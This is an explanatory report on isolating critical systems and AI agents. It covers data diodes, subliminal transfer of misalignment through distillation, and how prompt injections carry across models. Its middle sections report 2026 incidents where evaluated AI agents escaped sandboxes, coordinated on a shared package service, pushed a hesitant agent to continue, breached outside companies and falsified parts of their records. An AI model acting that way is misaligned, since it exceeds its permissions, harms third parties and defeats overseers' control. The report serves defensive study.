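A USB stick can also carry data in the direction the diode blocks. It brings data into a plant that should only send, and on its way back it can carry secrets out of a network that should only receive. A 64-gigabyte stick holds about 512 billion bits, so a single visit can move far more data than any restricted channel would in years. Staff could put updates on write-once discs and destroy the discs inside the plant. This would prevent data from leaving on the discs, but they would still bring data in.

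### An AI system behind a one-way link

An AI system is easiest to place outside the plant, at the receiving end of a diode that only lets data out. There it can check a pump's readings for signs of wear, and an attacker who takes it over can't reach the pump through the diode. EPRI, the US electric power industry's research institute, describes a similar separation between plant operation and diagnostics, with no direct communication or feedback that could affect operation.

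Even with a one-way link, a compromised AI system can affect the plant through people, for example if an operator stops the pump because the system falsely reports a failing bearing. EPRI's answer is to write procedures so that operators don't use unverified diagnostic data to run the plant. At the waterworks, the procedure could have an operator inspect the bearing before stopping the pump, which takes longer but doesn't require trusting the AI system.

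An AI system could also receive a plant's logs through an inward diode and search them for signs of an attack. Anyone who can write to those logs could insert an instruction to ignore the intrusion. The compromised system couldn't attack the plant through the diode, but it could fail to raise the alarm, and staff couldn't tell this from normal operation. They would need to test the system regularly by sending it a harmless simulated attack and checking that it raises the alarm.

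Putting the AI agent in control of the pump, behind an outward diode, is more difficult. The diode only lets data out, so a model in a supplier's data centre couldn't send its decisions in. The waterworks would have to run the model on its own computers inside the plant. Staff outside could watch what the agent does but couldn't ask it why it slowed the pump, so they would have to decide in advance what it should record. A compromised agent might also record false reasons or false readings, so the plant should send out the pump's pressure separately, from an instrument that the agent can't alter.

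Nobody outside the plant could stop the agent either, because the diode would block a shutdown command just as it blocks an attacker's messages. The waterworks would need someone at the plant who can switch the agent off, or fixed limits in the pump's own software that the agent can't override.

These restrictions will tempt operators to add a second diode, pointing inward, so that staff can ask the agent questions and read its answers. That would recreate NCSC's anti-pattern, with a language model as the software that processes untrusted content. Checking the structure of the questions in hardware would help only if staff had to choose questions from a fixed list.

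Fixes would also reach the agent slowly. If researchers discovered a text that makes its model ignore its instructions, the supplier of an online model might correct this within days, but the waterworks would have to wait until somebody carried in a new version. Until then, the diode would block the text from the link, but the text could still arrive in a pump manual on a USB stick. The new version might also have learned harmful behaviour in training. A hash can confirm that the file is the one the supplier released, and a scanner can look for known malware, but neither would reveal such behaviour.

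## Compromise passed on through training data

A new model version can contain harmful behaviour because its supplier trained it on text that an older model wrote. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, often because the student is cheaper to run. The training data link the two models even if they never run at the same time or share a network. Deleting every example of the teacher's harmful behaviour can fail to break this link because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that have no visible connection with it.

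### Owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a July 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. Their best-known experiment had four steps.

1. The researchers told a model, GPT-4.1, that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher write lists of numbers and filtered out anything that referred to owls.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists, which means they trained the finished model a little further. This student never saw the instruction about owls.
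4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

Student models trained on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, gave the same answer 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't by itself produce the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

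To test whether particular numbers carried the trait, Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that this sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model. Order mattered less in their own experiments, where they replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in how often each number came first in an answer. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo. A supplier therefore can't rely on shuffling to clean a dataset.

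The same route can transmit misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers that the developer did not intend. Nature Asia reports that a student model trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher model gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science reports that one student model told a user who had had enough of their husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep".

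Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* that a teacher model can pass misalignment to a student model even if the teacher writes nothing. They made the teacher misaligned by training it on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. A student that began as the same aligned model then learned from the teacher on harmless requests. In one version of the experiment, the student imitated the teacher's answers, and in another, the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word. The student became misaligned in both versions, and more strongly in the second. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores a judge model gives to a student's attempts.

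A channel that passes only numbers or scores keeps instructions from reaching an agent at run time, but it may not protect a model later trained on that data.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and a teacher that start with the same parameters, or weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a matrix that records how much each output on the training data changes when each parameter changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to reduce this difference changes the student's parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this step with the teacher's own change shows whether the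 two point the same way:

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's have changed by (3, 1), and the output is the first parameter minus the second. The outputs differ by 3 − 1 = 2, and the student's step is a positive multiple of (2, −2). The second parameter moves the wrong way, but the step as a whole still points toward the teacher, because its dot product with the teacher's change is a positive multiple of 3 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 4. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the data, JΔ is zero and the student doesn't move.

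The theorem covers only the first small training step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the exact guarantee no longer holds over many steps, though part of the pull towards the teacher remains. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with small image classifiers, students learned more as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point, but only up to a certain distance, after which they learned less.

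A student can also move towards its teacher without picking up much of a particular trait. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognise both handwritten digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for digits. When the networks were small and simple, the student made the clothing error at about 41% of the teacher's rate, but when they were convolutional, a type designed for images, it made almost no such errors.

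The argument doesn't apply if the two models start with different parameters. The 500th parameter of one model may have a different function from the 500th parameter of the other, so a change that gives the teacher a trait may not give the student that trait.

### Whether a different base model blocks the transfer

A designer could therefore make two systems incompatible by building them on different base models, the pretrained models that suppliers adapt into finished products. Early results supported this. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that transfer fell to nearly zero when Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o.

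*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts a teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, and a student trained on numbers the teacher then generates learns nearly the same shift. When the researchers removed this shift from the teacher but kept the instruction, nearly all the transfer of the preference disappeared. But different models represent the same idea with different directions. Applying a model's own shift helped it predict number lists from a teacher of the same kind, whereas applying OLMo's shift made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

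Tang and colleagues have since shown that the barrier is incomplete. They trained many students on number lists under different settings and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The first four rows of the table are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The last column gives the counted students' median increase in the probability of naming the animal.

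| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A different base model greatly weakens the transfer, but in rare cases the transfer can still be large. In one pair that differed in both starting parameters and data order, the student's preference rose by 61 points. All these models are small and the traits are simple. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability got worse, which a supplier would probably notice.

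The barrier was much weaker when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The training text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered every possible next word, including "bear". When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a larger one. A supplier that relies on different base models for isolation should therefore be careful about sharing probabilities as well as text.

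Someone also has to check that the base models are different. Tang and colleagues found that published Pythia variants that were supposed to have different starting parameters actually had the same ones, so they had to train their own. A waterworks that buys its mail agent from one company and its pump agent from another could also end up with two adaptations of the same base model, so it should ask both suppliers which model they started from.

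Even between copies of one model, the transfer is inconsistent. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the parameters. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. Llama 3.1 models did not acquire the traits at all. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer when they trained all the parameters of a Pythia model, so full fine-tuning is not a dependable safeguard.

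Traits seem to pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues showed that political and religious preferences can pass between model families, including into Llama 3.1, through filtered English text, and that no data filter they tried reliably stopped this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links such transfer to requests that cover a wide range of subjects. One plausible reason is that text can carry faint associations that many models share, while the pattern in a list of numbers may affect only copies of the model that wrote it. Rewording the text doesn't necessarily remove the signal either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that two of five traits passed strongly through faithful paraphrases, though it tested only GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student.

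### The same words can persuade different models

Using different base models offers less protection against prompt injection, because all the agents still read the same language. In a large public competition, 44 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more robust models tested. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that these attacks worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that succeeded against one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL 235B, never worked on Opus 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. An attacker targeting a group of agents built on different models would therefore do better to write attacks against the strongest model in the group.

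Attacks that a computer generates by trial and error are much more specific to one model. They usually include a string of characters that makes little sense to a person but makes the model more likely to follow the injected instruction. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised such strings on Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models. The table gives their success rates.

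| Target model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Mixing model families would stop most of these strings, but the attacker could switch to ordinary persuasion. Suppose an attack has to work on both the mail agent and the pump agent, and each model fails against one attack in ten. If the failures were independent, one in a hundred attacks would get through, but if 60% of the attacks that work on the first model also work on the second, six in a hundred would.

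A different second model may be no better than another copy of the first. When the competition's researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models at a similar rate. If compromising one agent is enough to cause harm, adding a weaker model for variety increases the risk.

### What diversity costs

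Every additional base model needs its own updates and safety tests, because a defence that works on one model may fail on another, as happened in the simulated chemistry laboratory. An operator who requires three base models also has to give some of the work to the third-best model.

An operator who wants to know whether traits can pass between the models during training would need to test every pair. Tang and colleagues found that transfer can be much stronger in one direction than the other, so each pair needs two tests. Three models require six tests and ten require 90, before counting different traits or training methods. Each new version of a model would need its own tests.

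The biggest drawback is probably the loss of training data. A supplier that keeps teacher and student incompatible can't train the next version of a model on the current version's outputs, although developers often do this. It would have to pay people to write new examples or use another family's outputs, which may have faults of their own. Another family's probabilities are also harder to use, because models often divide text into different word fragments. Tang and colleagues had to restrict their comparison to the fragments both models shared.

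A supplier that blocks harmful traits by changing the base model might also lose a way of removing them. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned student, but their students and teachers came from the same model.

The waterworks could avoid some of these costs by never training the pump agent on another agent's output, but then it couldn't use years of maintenance requests that show how the job is done. If it does use the mail agent's logs, it should record which model wrote each entry, so that it can retrain the pump agent without those entries if that model turns out to be compromised.

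## AI test environments that were less isolated than intended

Before a supplier releases a new model, it tests what the model can do, including how well it can break into computers. Suppliers usually run these cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that make a released model refuse such work, so the test environment has to keep the model away from real systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company meant to isolate its AI agents in the summer of 2026. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer in the cloud that limits what the agent's code can do and whether it can affect anything outside. The sandbox had no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend agents in separate runs to communicate. OpenAI left one route open so that agents could install software from an internal package service. In July 2026, agents left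 this environment and reached other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

This started with agents looking for ways to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, not with an outside attacker. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with an unsolvable task rarely gave up, so those tasks tested the isolation most severely.

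### One service shared by separate runs

The runs were meant to be separate, but they shared a package service, which agents used as a message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their makers, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

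As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the software behind the service was never explicitly designed to isolate its users from each other. Agents could see what others were installing before any of them tried to communicate, and they could post messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. The runs were therefore connected from the start, although agents had to exploit flaws to reach the internet.

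If 1,200 sandboxed agents share a service on which each can leave something for the others, the service links 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs of agents, even though a network diagram would show only one line from each sandbox to the service. Dividing the agents among 100 copies of the service, with 12 agents on each, would reduce this to 6,600 pairs, and giving every agent its own copy would leave none.

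Agents also compromised one another over this link. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents read the board and refused to join.

A designer could give each run its own read-only copy of the packages and delete the copy when the run ends. This takes more storage, and an agent that needs a missing package can't finish its task. A shared service with a fixed list of packages would still let agents communicate if they could see one another's requests. With 1,024 packages to choose from, each visible request can carry 10 bits, so 66 requests could convey 100 characters of ordinary text. A shared service therefore has to hide each run's requests from other runs, as well as refuse any files the run tries to upload.

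### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to notice the link before the attack. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
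| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents using the board. On-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It later rebuilds the package service, which erases the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board in the rebuilt service |
| 11 July | Agents begin breaking into Hugging Face's servers |
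| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

The June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The staff who received it had identified the board but underestimated its significance. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board. They closed a known security hole and removed exposed credentials, but the rebuilt service still linked the runs, so the agents could start again.

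OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The company's claim may also overstate how well the monitor works, because OpenAI improved it using what it learned from this incident.

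Under a new rule, responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach in June, when staff evidently wanted a reason before stopping activity. The rule will interrupt some harmless tests, and half an hour is still a long time for agents. The July board carried an average of about 280 messages every 30 minutes.

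A later incident suggests that stopping a run may now take longer than detecting a problem with it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the allegations, which no court has tested. The state alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during training and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

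The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson responds in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

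### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's models reached real systems through a much simpler failure. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its testing partner, Irregular, ran exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on a simulated network. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the test systems connected to the public internet, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither company knew.

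The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, so a model that encountered a real company had some reason to think the company was part of the exercise. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that one model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Another continued after recognising that its target was probably real, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Defense One (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the models might have behaved differently if they had been told they were online. The mistaken belief that the tests were isolated may therefore have made both the models and Anthropic less cautious.

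These failures were rare and hard to notice afterwards. Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did not discover a fourth case, from January, until August. Months without a complaint are therefore poor evidence that a test environment is isolated.

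Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute had a different cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. Better isolation would have prevented this, but the institute could not then have run the test as designed.

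### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work while they repaired their test environments. OpenAI's main training pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest training run to 28 August. Axios reported Anthropic's pause in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

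| Company | Work paused | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra models | Until each job meets stricter security requirements |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Several weeks |
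| Anthropic | Its own evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and Reuters reported on 31 August that outside testing had resumed, so the pause lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. Pausing evaluations also harms safety, because a company learns less about what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI says it is moving safety and alignment work to the stricter environments first, which should limit this harm.

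OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and changing its network so that one compromised service can't by itself open a route to the internet. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. Anthropic said it would monitor test transcripts more closely and check its partners' infrastructure more rigorously.

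### Evidence of isolation before a run

An engineer could start by listing everything a run can read from or write to. OpenAI knew about its package service, so its list would have included the service as a route for installing software. To reveal the problem, the list also had to record who else could use the service, which would have shown the link between the runs, and what the service could reach, which would have shown that it had internet access. But engineers can list only the connections they know about. Anthropic and Irregular would have written "no internet access" on their lists, and the engineers at Davis-Besse would have left out the consultant's line.

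A reachability test checks a sandbox's isolation directly, without relying on what people believe about it. A program inside the sandbox tries to contact an outside computer that the tester controls. This test would probably have exposed Anthropic's error in seconds. To check for links between runs, a program in one run could leave a harmless marker in every service it can use, and a program in another run could look for the marker. That would probably have revealed that OpenAI's shared service linked separate runs.

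Such tests can still miss routes that depend on unknown flaws. OpenAI says it had tested and validated its sandbox, but agents then found previously unknown flaws in the package service. Agents may also make far more attempts than any test includes. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a hidden route, a test with 1,000 attempts would find it about 10% of the time, while 30,000 agents making one attempt each would find it about 95% of the time. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and any that found a route could tell the others.

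OpenAI plans to use its own models to attack its isolation continuously, which should uncover more of these routes. But a model able to find them also needs an isolated environment to run in. Test results become outdated when the configuration changes, so engineers should repeat at least the simple checks before every run.

Independent inspectors are less likely to share the company's assumptions, but they can examine only what their time and access allow. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI after the attack. Their investigation focused on one week and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the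 limits of the investigation "terrifying". In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record, so an inspector needs logs that the agents can't alter.

Later agreements give inspectors more time. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR that will initially run for eight weeks. METR will have access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks, which concern how the models behave and how that behaviour is monitored, and do not include checking whether the sandboxes are isolated.

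In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A similar condition would seriously limit an inspection of isolation, because an engineer's recollection may be the only evidence of an undocumented link.

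Researchers warn in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Companies can also make agents less inclined to look for a way out. OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its public ChatGPT service could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But these safeguards may also hide some of the abilities the evaluation is meant to measure, and they may not be enough in a large evaluation. If one agent in 100 would otherwise attack the infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction among 30,000 agents still leaves about three attackers, and one may be enough if it can tell the other agents what it found.

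## Disconnecting from a compromised partner and reconnecting

OpenAI and Anthropic could pause their tests while they repaired the isolation, but US hospitals had to keep treating patients when criminals attacked Change Healthcare in February 2024. Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group's Optum division, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Organisations that used it had to decide how much of Optum to disconnect from and when to reconnect.

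### Who cut which links

In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that on 12 February the criminals used compromised login details to enter a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. They moved through Change's systems and copied data. On 21 February they encrypted the systems with ransomware, which makes data unusable until the victim pays. UnitedHealth didn't yet know how they had got in, so it immediately cut all connections to Change's data centres.

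The next day, the American Hospital Association published an advisory, *UnitedHealth Group's Change Healthcare Experiencing Cyberattack that Could Impact Health Care Providers* (American Hospital Association, 2024). It recommended that affected or exposed organisations consider disconnecting from all of Optum until an independent party judged it safe.

The American Hospital Association narrowed that advice about a day later, on 23 February, to the applications that Change had listed as unavailable. Three days after that, in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (2024), it urged hospitals to reconsider immediately any disconnection from Optum services that UnitedHealth had declared safe, because disconnecting could disrupt care. The main new evidence was UnitedHealth's statement that it was highly confident its other systems were unaffected. The association still told hospitals to evaluate this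 for themselves, but few hospitals could have inspected Optum's network.

Witty told senators that the emergency cut had worked, since nobody had found any spread beyond Change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attackers had already been inside Change for nine days and UnitedHealth Group says the attack stopped at Change's firewall, so that boundary may have held without the cut. The cut also came too late to prevent the data theft. Cutting the connection was still reasonable, because the company didn't know where the attackers were.

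### What hospitals lost

The disruption on 22 February reached all US military pharmacies worldwide, according to *AHA urges facilities to disconnect from Optum after cyberattacks* (Becker's Hospital Review). Most insurers could not process claims, the American Hospital Association (2024) later told the Senate Finance Committee. The association surveyed US hospitals between 9 and 12 March, received nearly 1,000 responses, and published the results in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals' Finances* (American Hospital Association, 2024).

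| What hospitals reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A financial impact | 94% |
| An impact on cash flow | 82% |
| A direct impact on patient care | 74% |
| Difficulty in switching to another company that passes on claims | 67% |
| Workarounds that were only somewhat successful | 81% |
| Workarounds that were not successful | 11% |

Nearly 40% of respondents said patients had trouble getting care because insurers' approvals were delayed. Of the hospitals with cash-flow problems, nearly 60% put the effect at $1 million a day or more, and just over a third said it affected more than half their revenue. That third is about 27% of all respondents, although the American Hospital Association's *AHA Testimony for Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Cybersecurity* (2024) describes it as a third of all respondents.

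These figures don't measure the harm caused by disconnecting. The ransomware had already made Change's systems unusable, so a hospital that kept its link open would not have had its claims processed either. Disconnecting did cut hospitals off from Optum services that still worked, but the survey did not measure that loss separately. Hospitals also chose whether to respond, and those in the most trouble may have been more likely to.

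The survey shows how hard it is to replace a partner at short notice. The American Hospital Association told Congress that manual processes were often ineffective. Its *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* says the impact on a hospital depended partly on its cash reserves and on whether it had other suppliers. UnitedHealth sent some of the work to Change's competitors, and by 26 April it had advanced more than $6.5 billion to hospitals and other providers.

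### Proof before reconnecting

By 7 March, 15 days after the cut, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again. UnitedHealth began relaunching its software for preparing medical claims on 18 March, according to the Nebraska Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyber Attack*. On 1 May, ten weeks after the cut, Change's payment processing was still at about 86% of its earlier level.

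Much of this time went into rebuilding. UnitedHealth replaced thousands of laptops, changed credentials and rebuilt the data-centre network. It restored two of its claims services from backups that it judged clean, using what it called a "safe restore date". A backup from 20 February, the day before the visible attack, might not have been safe, because the attackers had been inside the company's systems since 12 February. An earlier backup is less likely to contain their changes, but it lacks more recent records.

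UnitedHealth promised that no service would return until several organisations had scanned it, an outside firm was monitoring it, and the security firms Mandiant or Palo Alto Networks had cleared it. For the two claims services, another firm, Bishop Fox, also tried to break in through their internet-facing systems. Customers could request the documents before reconnecting.

Even so, on 26 March CHIME (2024), an association of hospital IT leaders, wrote to the US health department that many providers were reluctant to reconnect without statements from outside assessors, and that many didn't know such statements now existed. Providers also wanted to know what Change was doing to prevent another attack and who would be liable if a weakness came to light after they had reconnected, neither of which a scan can show.

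Waiting for better proof that a partner is safe costs money. If a hospital loses $1 million for each day it stays disconnected, and reconnecting to a partner that is still compromised would cost it $50 million, another day of inspection is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of reconnecting to a compromised partner by at least two percentage points. The $50 million figure is invented, and $1 million a day probably overstates the loss, because insurers will eventually pay many of the delayed claims.

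### Planning to operate while cut off

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched CI Fortify in May 2026 to help critical infrastructure operators prepare for such cuts. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should assume that, in a conflict, their phone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to their operational technology (OT). They should be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", and should practise replacing systems and working by hand in case the isolation fails.

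If attackers are already inside a system, cutting its outside links can stop them from sending new commands or copying data out. It doesn't remove malicious programs they have already installed, so one set to run on a certain date will still run.

CISA advises operators to start with their critical customers, such as a nearby military base, decide how much service those customers need, and identify the equipment required to provide it. CISA's acting director acknowledged that this approach suits some sectors better than others. A power company can supply one customer and not another, but water systems aren't designed for that, so the waterworks would probably have to keep most of its supply running. CISA is also inspecting some operators' plans, but the inspections are at a pilot stage and rely on regional offices that have lost many staff.

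NCSC described three ways to isolate a site in its January 2026 principles.

| Strategy | What the operator cuts | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | Every outside connection | Little, so it suits sites with few internal barriers |
| Single service | Only the affected service or supplier | Separately controlled connections |
| Whole site with hardware-enforced flows | Everything except flows that hardware restricts, such as readings leaving through a data diode | The hardware, already installed |

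Cutting a single service causes the least disruption, but only works if the operator knows which service is compromised. UnitedHealth didn't know this on 21 February and cut off all of Change's data centres. The hospital association first advised a broad cut, then a narrow one as it received more information. With the third strategy, the waterworks could cut everything else and still send its pressure readings to the office. NCSC adds that some flows may need to continue if losing them would be unsafe or cause harm on a national scale.

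An operator can also disconnect in stages. The July advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives a five-step example for a fictitious electricity company. The last column applies these steps to the waterworks.

| Step | What the company cuts | What the waterworks would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the OT network | Engineers can't adjust the pump from home |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Engineers in the office have to go to the plant |
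| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | The pump agent can't receive service dates from the mail agent |
| 4 | Less important links to other OT networks | Staff have to phone some neighbouring waterworks |
| 5 | All remaining links to vital systems | Staff have to arrange everything with outsiders themselves |

The operator should decide in advance what triggers each step. For example, news of a break-in at a supplier might trigger step 1, and signs of an intruder in the office network might trigger step 3. Staff then don't have to argue during an attack about whether disconnecting is worth the disruption.

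The staged plan works best when staff can see a threat building. The attackers at Change stayed hidden for nine days, and the ransomware was the first clear sign of the attack. An operator then has no time for steps 1 to 4, so staff need to be able to carry out step 5 on its own. ASD's ACSC also says a staged plan must still aim for total isolation of the most vital systems.

Some organisations can't isolate themselves completely because they provide connections as a service, as Change did. ASD's ACSC advises organisations that depend on internet-facing systems to strengthen their boundary and prepare to rebuild quickly.

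### Dependencies that make a planned cut fail

When a plant disconnects, its own systems can fail if they rely on outside clocks, logins or certificates. ASD's ACSC also lists storage, backups and documents among such shared services. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's analysis, adds licence servers. The table gives examples of how each could fail at the waterworks.

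| Shared service | What could happen after the cut |
|---|---|
| Logins | Engineers can't log in to the pump's console |
| Names and addresses | A restarted computer gets no network address, and programs can't find each other by name |
| Time | Clocks drift until login systems reject requests with the wrong time |
| Security certificates | A certificate expires, and machines stop trusting each other |
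| Storage and servers | The pump agent stops because its files are on an office machine |
| Backups | Nobody can restore a failed controller |
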